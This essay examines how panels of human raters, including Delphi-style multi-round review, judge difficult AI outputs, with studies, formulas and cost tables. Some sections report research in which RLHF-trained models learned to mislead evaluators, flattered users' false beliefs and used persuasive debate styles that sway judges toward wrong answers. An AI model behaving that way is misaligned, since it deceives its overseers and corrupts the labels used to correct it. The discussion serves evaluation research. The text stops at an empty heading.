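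Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to the raters giving nearly everything a high score, which leaves little variation to agree about. This explanation fits the scores for how well the AI handled accents, which averaged 4.88 out of 5, but it fits speech clarity less well. One rater's average clarity score was 3.74 and another's was 4.85, and all three raters were within a point of one another on only 50.7% of recordings. The paper reports 90.9% agreement on clarity, but that figure compares an AI judge with the raters' average, so it can hide wide differences among the raters.

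The same raters did well when the fault was obvious. When the researchers distorted eight good recordings by clipping the loudest sounds, the panel's average score for audio clarity fell by at least a point every time. But on ordinary calls, the raters' audio clarity rankings had an average correlation of only 0.07. A panel can therefore pass a test with planted errors and still score ordinary outputs unreliably. The study did not measure agreement before the meeting, so the meeting may have improved it slightly.

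### Reconsidering after seeing a verdict

A second look can also produce agreement that disappears when other people judge without seeing the first answer. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested AI forecasts of future research. An AI judge decided whether a later paper matched a forecast, and the researchers wanted to know whether people would agree with its decisions.

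One expert labelled 80 pairs of forecasts and papers without seeing the AI's verdicts, then reconsidered the disagreements after reading its verdicts and reasons. The expert's final labels agreed with 36 of the AI's 40 matches (90%). In a later study, eight people labelled 340 pairs without seeing the AI's verdicts. By their labels, only 45.6% of the AI's matches were correct.

Part of the problem was that the expert reopened only the disagreements. Suppose the expert had first accepted 25 of the 40 matches. Rereading the other 15 could raise that number but never lower it, because the expert would not recheck the 25. Any mistake that the AI and the expert had both made would go uncorrected.

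This cannot explain the whole drop from 90% to 45.6%, because the later study also used different people and a different sample, and gave those people only brief instructions while the AI had a detailed rubric. The eight people also agreed poorly with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135 on the 30 pairs that at least two of them had labelled. Li and colleagues rightly treat neither result as the AI's true accuracy. A Delphi panel that asks only outliers to reconsider faces a similar risk, since the majority never has to review its own answers.

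*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a safer way to recheck labels. The researchers picked 50 medical calculations from those whose original and newer labels differed most. A physician saw only the patient's details and the question, and in most cases worked out the answer from scratch. The result could support either label, both or neither. The researchers released the labels from before and after this step so others can see what changed. The weakness is that only one physician decided each case.

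*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends the same protection for panels. Clinicians should first rate without seeing an AI judge's score or one another's ratings, and researchers should decide in advance how to resolve disagreements. The paper cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which specialist supplied the reference labels. If the three had met and agreed on one set of labels, readers would have seen a single accuracy figure and no sign of this uncertainty.

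### Specialists grading retinal images

Eye specialists have a longer record of settling disagreements in rounds. Doctors use photographs to grade the severity of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Some early signs are tiny and easy to miss, like the wrong dose in the treatment plan.

In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had retina specialists grade images independently and then discuss their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which served as the reference label. A majority vote of general ophthalmologists caught 83.8% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the rest. In 36% of the disagreements between the vote and the consensus, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms (small bulges in blood vessels).

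This shows that a majority of qualified people can miss the same small feature. It is weaker evidence that discussion led the specialists to find it, because they also knew more about retinas than the ophthalmologists. Before discussion, individual specialists matched the eventual consensus with kappas of 0.82 to 0.91, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the ophthalmologists. The specialists' kappas are biased upward because their own opinions helped form the consensus. After discussion, they matched it by definition, so the study has no independent measure of how much their accuracy improved.

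Reliability is easier to test. *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019) compared five panels of three retina specialists, all grading the same 499 images. One panel settled its disagreements in person. The other four worked remotely, with graders taking turns to review each disputed image until they agreed. The remote panels' final grades agreed closely with those of the in-person panel, with weighted kappas between 0.921 and 0.963.

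These results are the best evidence here that separate panels can reach nearly the same answers after several rounds. They cover only final grades, so they do not show how closely the panels would have agreed if each had taken a simple majority vote on its first grades. Two of the remote panels also graded specific visible features, and they needed fewer rounds. That supports asking raters of AI outputs to identify particular errors before they argue about an overall score.

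Judging a photograph is only partly like checking a long AI-written argument. A grader can point to a red dot, and a colleague can look at it within seconds. A colleague can also quickly confirm a wrong dose or a false citation once someone has found it. But a colleague may need an hour to check whether a gap in an argument matters, and two careful readers may still disagree.

### Predicting whether research findings will replicate

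Research papers are closer to long arguments, and replication studies give a later check on experts' judgments. The repliCATS project used panels to predict whether repeating a study would produce a statistically significant result in the same direction. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) describe its method in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process*. It follows the IDEA protocol, a modified form of Delphi with four steps:

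1. **Investigate.** Each person reads about the claim and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability that it will replicate, with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons, and members question one another. The purpose is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and nobody has to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each person privately gives a second set of estimates.
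4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

This has more of Delphi's features than any of the human ratings of AI outputs described above. It differs from Delphi mainly in its discussion, in which members may recognise one another.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, tested the protocol with five groups of five people, who judged 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. The final judgments were correct for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 94%. People who considered a wider range of reasons tended to be more accurate.

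Accuracy was much lower on newer research. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked groups whether 100 claims would replicate and ran 29 new replications. After discussion, experienced participants classified 61% of the replicated claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Beginners changed their estimates more after hearing from their peers. The drop from 84% suggests that the protocol cannot compensate when even experienced people have little evidence to judge by.

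These percentages all describe judgments after discussion, so they do not show how much the discussion contributed. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier test, outside repliCATS, that compared judgments before and after feedback and discussion. It randomly divided 76 people into eight groups to estimate 14 future events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages almost always beat individuals, and revising after feedback and discussion improved both individual and group judgments. The study did not test whether using the discussion time to recruit more independent forecasters would have helped more.

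A replication can give a misleading result, and predicting replications differs from rating AI outputs. A forecaster can do well by knowing that small studies with surprising results often fail to replicate, without finding the flaw in a particular paper. Such general patterns are much less helpful to a rater who has to decide whether step 14 of an AI's argument is valid.

### A direct comparison at equal cost

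These studies differ most in whether people privately judged the same item again.

| Study | Second judgment of the same item | Resemblance to judging a long AI-written argument |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Agreed in a meeting, for large gaps only | Low: rated how hard questions were |
| *When Empathy Misses the Goal* | Agreed by two people, for large gaps only | Moderate: real AI replies, but about advice |
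| *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* | Agreed by two people, for gaps above one point | High: step-by-step AI arguments |
| *QEDBench* | Third expert decided | High: step-by-step AI arguments |
| Badawi and colleagues | None: new items after the workshop | Moderate: real AI replies, but about counselling |
| Sayyad and colleagues | None: main rating after the practice meeting | Low: mostly sound quality |
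| Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues | Repeated in turn until all agreed | Low to moderate: small errors, but quick to check |
| Wintle, Smith and colleagues | Private, after discussion | Moderate to high: technical claims, but a forecast |

The proof-grading studies used hard AI outputs, and repliCATS used a procedure close to anonymous multi-round review. No published trial appears to have combined the two by randomly assigning hard AI outputs to either this kind of review or single-pass labelling at equal cost. The MicroTalk experiments with crowd workers compared written arguments with extra votes at the same pay, but the workers labelled single sentences using fixed rules.

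A large project could supply the rater time for such a trial. Suppose single-pass labelling gets 75% of hard outputs right and the researchers want to detect a rise to 85%. They would need about 250 outputs in each arm for the usual 80% chance of detecting it. At 80 minutes of rater time per output, the whole trial would take about 670 hours, compared with the more than 1,000 hours of human evaluation for *QEDBench*. Giving the same outputs to separate raters in both arms would probably reduce the number needed. Finding 250 or more difficult outputs whose correct labels don't come from another panel, such as computer-checked proofs or documents with planted errors, would be harder than finding the rater time.

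## Errors the whole panel shares

The main objection to anonymous multi-round review is that it can only spread knowledge that somebody on the panel already has. If nobody knows that a dose is wrong, the panelists can't learn it from each other in a second round.

### When nobody sees the wrong dose

In the treatment-plan case, the fifth rater noticed the wrong dose. Suppose instead that the regulator lowered the drug's maximum dose last month and none of the five raters knows. All five compare the dose with the old limit and accept the plan.

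The facilitator then sends out the results, which are five votes to none. In their notes, the reviewers write that the plan follows the usual steps, and two add that the dose is within the limit, so the shared mistake now looks like something somebody has checked. In the second round all five accept the plan again, probably with more confidence. The review ends there if the rule is to stop once votes are stable. It would have ended after the first round if the rule were to stop at consensus or to send only split votes to another round.

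Single-pass labelling has the same problem. Eight raters with the same training would all accept the plan, and their agreement would count as strong evidence in a Dawid-Skene model, which assumes that raters err independently. The objection therefore applies to both procedures and gives no reason to prefer either.

Adding raters makes a panel less likely to miss an error by chance. If each rater has the earlier one-in-five chance of spotting a wrong dose, the chance that everyone misses it falls from 33% with five raters to 17% with eight. The larger panel helps if the others listen to the rater who spots the error. But if everyone misses it because of a gap in their training, adding raters with the same training doesn't help.

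The procedure could still expose a shared error, because a panelist who has to write a reason may look up the limit to cite it and so bring the panel new information. But panelists have little motive to look it up when the vote is unanimous.

### What averaging cannot remove

For numerical scores, a formula shows how much error is left after averaging. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, measure a crowd's accuracy by its expected squared error, which depends on the members' biases and on how their judgments correlate. If all raters have the same bias and are equally accurate, this comes to:

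expected squared error of the mean = b² + v × (r + (1 − r) / n)

Here b is the common bias, the average amount by which the raters score too high or too low. The variance of one rater's errors around that bias is v, the correlation between two raters' errors is r, and the number of raters is n. The table sets v to 1 and omits the squared bias, which is the same in every row.

| Raters | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.3) |
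|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

With a correlation of 0.3, adding raters cannot bring the error below 0.30 plus the squared bias. If every rater adds half a point to anything that sounds polished, the squared bias is 0.25, and a panel of five has an error of 0.69.

Correlation between raters' errors also makes extra votes less useful relative to a second round. Going from five raters to eight cuts the error by more than a third when errors are independent, but only by about an eighth when r is 0.3. In that case, a second round that brings in even a little useful information may reduce the error more than the extra votes would.

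We can also express the loss as the number of independent raters who would do as well. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives that number as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) for n raters with correlation r. Five raters with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones. Twelve raters whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent raters. Averaging still smooths out their random errors, so the panel looks more reliable than it is.

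### How feedback raises the correlation

Feedback makes panelists' errors more alike, because each revised score partly reflects everyone else's. If the five raters with r = 0.3 each move halfway to the group's mean, each rater's error variance falls from 1 to 0.58, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to about 0.70. The mean does not move, as in the earlier three-rater example, so its expected squared error is still 0.44. A higher correlation after feedback is therefore harmless by itself, but feedback does harm when people with good private information give it up to follow the group.

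In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Users who looked at a page with past earnings and other people's forecasts were more accurate individually, but the group's average became less accurate because users put less weight on what they alone knew. The researchers then hid that page from randomly chosen users, collected their "blind" forecasts, restored the page and let them revise. The blind average was more accurate for ten of 13 stocks, the revised average was more accurate for two, and they tied for one. Estimize switched to blind forecasting.

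The result comes from only thirteen stocks. The users saw numbers without written reasons, so it counts more against score feedback than against Delphi as a whole. It also conflicts with the picture-estimation experiments, in which feedback improved the group's median. Perhaps the forecasters had more private information to lose.

A bias that everyone shares is harder to shift. People tend to underestimate large quantities, and Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) report in *Crowd control* that showing people randomly chosen estimates from others did not reduce this tendency in earlier studies. Madirolas and de Polavieja point out that social influence in a biased crowd gathers the estimates more tightly around the wrong value.

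### Why AI outputs make shared errors likelier

People who don't understand a subject tend to write vaguely about it or get the terms wrong, which often gives a careless reader some warning. AI systems can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so raters lose a cue they all use, and they lose it on the same items.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study of errors in conversations between people and AI, evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual mistakes. Every panelist will therefore tend to give a higher score to a long, formal answer with many references. This adds to the bias or to r in the formula, and collecting more votes doesn't remove either.

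Training can make this worse. Developers who train a model on human approval penalise it for errors that raters catch and reward it for errors they miss, so the errors that remain will tend to be convincing.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how one error shared by raters, favoring answers that agree with a user's false belief, can grow. Raters may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief. A reward model trained on their choices then gives agreeable answers slightly higher scores, and selecting responses by score magnifies the effect. Suppose one response in five agrees with the user's mistake and the reward model always scores those responses a little higher. A system that draws eight responses and keeps the one with the highest score will agree with the mistake 83% of the time.

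Real reward models do not consistently favor agreement with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and for each question compared 64 responses that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the rest. So training on approval does not always produce flattery, and better labels should reduce it. A multi-round panel could supply better labels when one rater sees that the agreeable answer is false, but not when every rater shares the user's misconception.

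### Raters who approve convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an early test of whether this happens in practice. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After training on a reward for human preferences, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved its incorrect answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on programming problems. The time limit probably matters a great deal, and many rating projects have a similar one.

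Two papers from 2025 found the same tension in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* found that training on feedback raised evaluators' satisfaction but also increased empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths and unverified claims on one benchmark. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that the changes that made AI systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

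More recent experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) show that people may hardly notice when an AI model is wrong. Students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, the model argued against the student's own answer on the last question and persuaded the student 79% of the time. It did no worse when its answer was false (82%) than when it was true (76%). The students' average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

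Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust a reliable model more than an unreliable one. They followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that information, students followed an always-wrong model 48% of the time and an always-right one 38%. Most raters aren't told afterwards whether the output they approved was correct, so experience alone may not teach a panel which outputs to distrust.

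These figures are probably higher than a rating project would see. The researchers chose a final question that the student was unsure about, the model was trying to persuade, and the conversations averaged little more than a minute. A specialist with reference books should be harder to mislead, although hard outputs are by definition those that competent raters are unsure about.

### Different knowledge, more tools and more time

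The most direct remedy is to add someone to the panel who doesn't share the gap. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', even if that person is somewhat less skilled. In the formula's example, adding a sixth rater of the same kind to the five with r = 0.3 lowers the variance part of the error from 0.44 to 0.42. Adding one whose errors are unrelated to the others' lowers it to 0.36, even if that rater's error variance is twice as large.

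Even the pharmacist suggested earlier would help with the treatment plan only if they had read the regulator's notice. Organisers have to guess which knowledge the panel is missing, and they may lack it themselves. They also have to make sure the panel considers the newcomer's reasons, because one vote in six would still lose.

Giving raters tools and time to check facts helps more generally. A rater who must check every dose against the current official table does not need to know already that a dose changed last month. This works only where a trustworthy source exists, and it creates a new risk if everyone uses the same one. If five raters ask the same AI assistant, they can all repeat its mistake.

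### AI critiques and debate

An AI system can also supply knowledge that the panel lacks, by critiquing the output or debating another AI about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people on technical topics that few of them knew. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, and some chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others instead heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, and their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

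An accuracy of 57.6% is still low when a coin toss gives 50%, although the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. When the researchers combined people's separate judgments after the debate by confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Other participants discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. They had all read the same arguments, so they may have had little left to tell one another. This is one experiment with open discussion and non-experts, but it suggests that outside information can matter more than another round among people who lack it.

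Results vary with the topic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging COVID-19 claims reached 70.1% accuracy with the help of a debate, while AI judges given human-like profiles reached 78.5%.

Debate also gives a skilled arguer room to mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective puzzles with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments, sometimes the right side's and sometimes the wrong side's, in a style meant to exploit common weaknesses in human judgment. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may mislead people less. But a developer who trains models to win debates would select for persuasive style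 in much the same way.

One bad argument can lead raters on a Delphi panel away from a correct answer. A mistaken AI critique reaches more raters, because the facilitator would normally send it to everyone, and it pushes all the scores in the same direction. A critic built on the same model as the system that wrote the output may also fail to catch that system's errors.

Several AI critics are not necessarily much better than one. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. The gain was small because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

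### Planted errors as a test of the panel

Planted errors, suggested earlier as a way to weight individual raters, can also show how much a whole panel misses. *EduPanel* (2026) describes such a test with an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They did not always act on what they noticed, and revised their own ratings only slightly more often after a planted error (21%) than after a correct output (17%). Panels would benefit from recording objections separately from scores, to keep a record of doubts that don't change a rating.

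Planted errors can also show whether raters tend to miss the same things. If five raters each caught 44% of the errors independently, all five would miss only about 6% of them. If all five miss 30%, their misses are strongly correlated, and the missed errors show what kind of knowledge the panel needs. As before, the test covers only errors that the organisers think to plant.

### Formal proof and the lattice results

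For some mathematical and software outputs, a program can check the work in place of the raters. Every step of a formal proof is written in a language that the program can check against fixed rules. Fatigue and persuasive prose do not affect the result, so the raters do not need to vote on the steps. But the program verifies only the statement as written. People still have to decide whether that statement means what they think it means, and what follows from it.

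Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published on 30 November 2026, are a good example. Lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and is meant to withstand quantum computers. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that the company used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that the proofs had passed Lean 4, a widely used proof checker. The validity of the mathematics was therefore not in doubt, but people wanted to know whether their encrypted data was safe.

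Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). CIRG concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack falls far short of breaking the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

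The reasoning depends on facts outside the theorem. The attack's running time grows roughly as n^(c × log n), where n is the size of each structured part of the lattice and c is a constant that this kind of theorem leaves open. That is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, so the result is important in theory. But the standards fix n at 256. With base-2 logarithms, a constant of 1 would give 2^64 steps, which would be alarming, while a constant of 20 would give 2^1280, far beyond any conceivable computer. The experts, who used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The theorem also describes how the running time grows as the parts get larger, whereas stronger versions of the standards use more parts of the same size.

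Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. A panel of general raters who read a correct proof of a faster attack could easily have agreed that the attack does break it.

CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and says the key question is whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. That is a forecast, so it can't be checked with a proof checker yet. The group published a joint position without its members' individual estimates, so readers can't tell how closely the experts agreed about the risk. Collecting private estimates with reasons before the group conferred would have shown the extent of their agreement.

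## A panel procedure and its cost

The following procedure for anonymous multi-round review is designed for five raters who judge difficult outputs such as treatment plans or long proofs. Experiments have tested some of its details separately, but nobody has tested the other details or the procedure as a whole.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | Each rater works alone and gives a label, a confidence level and a short reason that points to a passage | Experiments on independence and written reasons; asking for confidence is a judgment |
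| Selection | Split items, low-confidence items and a sample of unanimous ones get a further review | Audits of unanimous labels; the sample size is a judgment |
| Exchange | Raters read one another's reasons, unsigned, before they see any vote count | Experiments on reasons; hiding the count is a judgment |
| Revision | Each rater privately gives a final label or marks the item as unresolvable | Indirect evidence from group experiments |
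| Stopping | The panel stops after two rounds unless a new fact has come up that someone can check | Limited evidence for two or three rounds; the exception is a judgment |
| Record | The project keeps first labels, final labels, reasons and remaining dissent | Follows from how aggregation models work |

### The first judgment

In the 2018 labelling experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, workers gave a confidence level with each label and highlighted the text that supported that label. Workers who expected others to disagree also chose the likely causes from a list: a fuzzy definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, easily missed details, a need for expertise, or personal taste.

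A rating project could use the same list to decide what to do with an item. The fifth rater on the treatment plan would tick "details that people could easily miss", which suggests the others should read the note about the dose. If several raters tick "missing context", someone should look for the missing information first.

Long outputs are easier to judge in parts. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people rate chatbot answers to medical questions, first as a whole and then section by section. Most of the longer answers with a perfect overall rating had an error in at least one section.

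### Why some unanimous items need review

If only split votes go to a second round, the panel will never catch an error that all five raters missed. Cecil and Freedman's study suggests such errors can be common. Its annotators, who were medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers, reviewed 1,741 sections that contained a factual claim. They disagreed about 402, unanimously found an error in 6 and unanimously passed the other 1,333.

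GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then flagged 389 sections that no annotator had flagged, including some that only one person had read. Medical experts reviewed these along with the disputed sections and a few others, 834 in all, and found errors in 692. They found none in the other 142, so at least 247 of the 389 sections contained an error in their view.

The true rate for unanimous sections is lower, because GPT-5 had picked out the suspicious ones. After reading the comments that alleged an error, the experts changed their label from "no error" to "error" for 8% of sections. Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but mistaken comment could have swayed the experts.

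Other audits have found far fewer errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI models judged product labels for online shops. An expert overturned none of 100 unanimous labels and 12 of 300 labels on which the models disagreed. But checking a product label is much easier than checking medical advice.

For *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, reviewers re-examined 90 of 1,400 tasks on which earlier labels had agreed. They worked without seeing those labels and found that two were wrong. Both errors were in a group of 149 tasks, from which the reviewers had sampled 25. That rate implies about 12 wrong labels in the whole group, or 0.85% of the 1,400 tasks.

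The error rate among unanimous items depends so much on the task that each project should measure its own. If reviewers check a random sample of n unanimous items and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. Finding no errors in 70 items would put it below about 4%.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document collection, uses a rule for selecting items to review that would also work for AI outputs. Annotators judged whether each document fitted its category, and the project lead reviewed every "no" or "unsure" answer and a sample of the "yes" answers. An AI judge can suggest more items to review, but some should still be chosen at random, because Cecil and Freedman's annotators caught errors that GPT-5 missed.

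When all five raters agree on an item, they have no disagreement to discuss, so the item should go to a new rater who doesn't know the earlier labels and has time to check claims against sources. If the new rater objects, the panel can consider the objection.

### Judgment Sieve

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a way to distinguish items that lack essential information from items on which raters really disagree. Raters marked a range of acceptable scores rather than a single score. A wide range means the rater finds the item ambiguous, while narrow ranges at different points on the scale mean raters disagree.

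ambiguity = average width of the ranges

disagreement = average of (overlap expected by chance − actual overlap)

Widths are fractions of the whole scale. The overlap is the share of one rater's range that another rater's range covers, and the overlap expected by chance is the width of the other rater's range. If one rater marks 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and another marks 6 to 8, ambiguity is 0.2, and disagreement is also 0.2 because the ranges don't overlap. If both raters mark 1 to 9, ambiguity is 0.8 and disagreement is −0.2, because they are unsure in the same way.

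Chen and Zhang tried two remedies on 50 pairs of words, which crowd workers rated for similarity, and 50 online comments, which other workers rated for toxicity. One remedy was to add context, either an example sentence for each word or the message that a comment had replied to. For the other, separate groups of two or three people discussed their disagreements and wrote guidelines, such as a rule that opposites count as similar. New workers then rated the items with the context or the guidelines.

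| Items | Remedy | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous 10% | Context | Ambiguity fell 21.4% | Ambiguity fell 25.7% |
| Most disputed 10% | Guidelines | Disagreement fell 22.2% | Disagreement fell 11.2% |
| All items | Context | Disagreement rose 2.06% | Disagreement rose 3.54% |

The increases in the last row were not significant by the study's standard. Guidelines had no significant effect when applied to every item. They also made the most disputed word pairs seem more ambiguous, perhaps because workers had more to consider.

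Chen and Zhang then simulated adding context to the most ambiguous tenth of items and guidelines to the most disputed tenth. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

Each reduction for a top tenth comes from only five items. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to get less extreme scores when new people rate them. This probably doesn't fully explain the reductions, because the remedy meant for the other problem produced no significant reduction in the same items.

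The experiment measured uncertainty and had no correct answers to compare with. Less uncertainty is not always better. For example, "bank" and "money" became more ambiguous when the example sentence was about a river bank, which was a reasonable response to the new information.

The method is most useful to a rating panel for sorting items that need more information from items that need discussion. If all five raters give wide ranges because the treatment plan omits the patient's kidney function, someone should find the test result. If four ranges are narrow and high and one is narrow and low, the raters should exchange reasons.

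### From exchange to final record

With five raters, anyone who reads all five reasons separately can count the votes. To hide the count, the facilitator has to list each distinct point once. Three notes saying the plan follows the usual steps become one line, and the note about the dose gets a line of its own.

After reading the list, each rater gives a final label privately and says which point, if any, changed their mind. The raters then see the count. If they are still divided about a fact, the project can consult an outside specialist or publish the split, but it shouldn't ask them to keep voting until they agree.

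The record should also show why an item remained unsettled. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* distinguishes documents that fit no category from those that fit several. A record of AI outputs could similarly distinguish between plans that lack the information needed to judge them and plans that are acceptable on one reading of the request but not another.

### The price of a second round

Suppose five raters each take 10 minutes to judge an item and write a reason, for a total of 50 minutes. A second judgment took only 4 minutes in the earlier example, but a rater who rereads a hard output in full may need another 10. At that rate, a second round for every item adds 50 minutes per item. If only the 30% of items in dispute go to a second round, it adds an average of 15 minutes per item, the same time that 1.5 more independent raters would take.

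The costs below use $130 an hour, the rate that Cecil and Freedman paid medical experts. They paid fact-checkers $30.

| Procedure | Rater minutes per item | Cost per item | Single-pass raters for the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters, one round | 50 | $108 | 5 |
| Second round for the disputed 30% | 65 | $141 | 6.5 |
| The same, plus a 20-minute check of one unanimous item in ten | 66.4 | $144 | 6.6 |
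| Second round for every item | 100 | $217 | 10 |

Reviewing some of the unanimous items takes little work because each needs one new rater instead of five. If a facilitator spends 3 minutes preparing the reasons for each disputed item, the average time per item rises by about a minute.

Extra raters can also be assigned only to disputed items, which is a stronger alternative to a second round than adding 1.5 votes to every item. The 50 minutes a second round takes on a disputed item is enough time for five new independent raters. If raters are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority in a three-to-two split is right 70% of the time. Five more votes raise that to 84%, so a second round would have to be right more than 84% of the time on these items to be a better use of the same time.

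Five more votes would hardly ever help on the faulty treatment plan, because at least four of the new raters would have to notice the problem with the dose just to tie the vote, and the chance of that is under 1%. The MicroTalk experiments, in which exchanging arguments worked better than adding votes for the same pay, also used questions that many people got wrong.

A project could instead use the time to label more items. For 1,000 items, the 15 extra minutes per item would be enough to collect five first-round labels on each of another 300. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) gives some support for this. In three sets of conversations labelled for emotion, a second extra label on the same item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over many items also beat concentrating it on a few in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them significantly.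 These results are about predicting labels, so they don't show which approach finds more errors.

For training data, 300 more items may well be more useful than cleaner labels on the disputed ones. A benchmark probably benefits more from the second round, because a wrong reference label lowers the score of every system that answers correctly.

### Dropout, delay, fatigue and pay

A second round works only if the raters return for it. Some Delphi studies have lost more than 90% of their panelists, according to *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025). Schaekermann and colleagues paid workers for each stage, added a bonus for completing every stage, and emailed reminders five minutes before each later stage.

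Delay depends largely on scheduling. Nello (2026) writes in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* that Delphi rounds often take two to six months, but the stages in the 2018 labelling experiment started an hour apart. Paid raters working in batches could probably finish both rounds within a few days, while the output is still fresh in their minds.

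Long sessions reduce the quality of both rounds. Annotators for *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), who looked for arguments with unstated parts, reported that the quality of their work dropped markedly after two hours. None of the five expected to finish the full dataset as planned. A panelist who spends 10 minutes on each hard output can judge 12 in two hours.

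Rowe and Wright recommend a panel of 5 to 20 experts. They cite two studies that found no clear difference in accuracy between Delphi panels of different sizes. One compared panels of 5, 7, 9 and 11 people, and the other compared panels of 3, 7 and 11. Larger groups were more accurate in Dalkey's almanac experiments, however, so the effect of panel size remains an open question. Five is the cheapest size in the recommended range.

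A flat fee can accidentally reward agreement. If disputed items require extra work, raters can save time by guessing what the others will say. Schaekermann and colleagues gave workers with few disputes additional items to label, so that agreeing did not shorten their session. Hourly pay would have a similar effect. Any bonus should depend on items with known answers, such as planted errors, and never on matching the panel.

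### AI as facilitator

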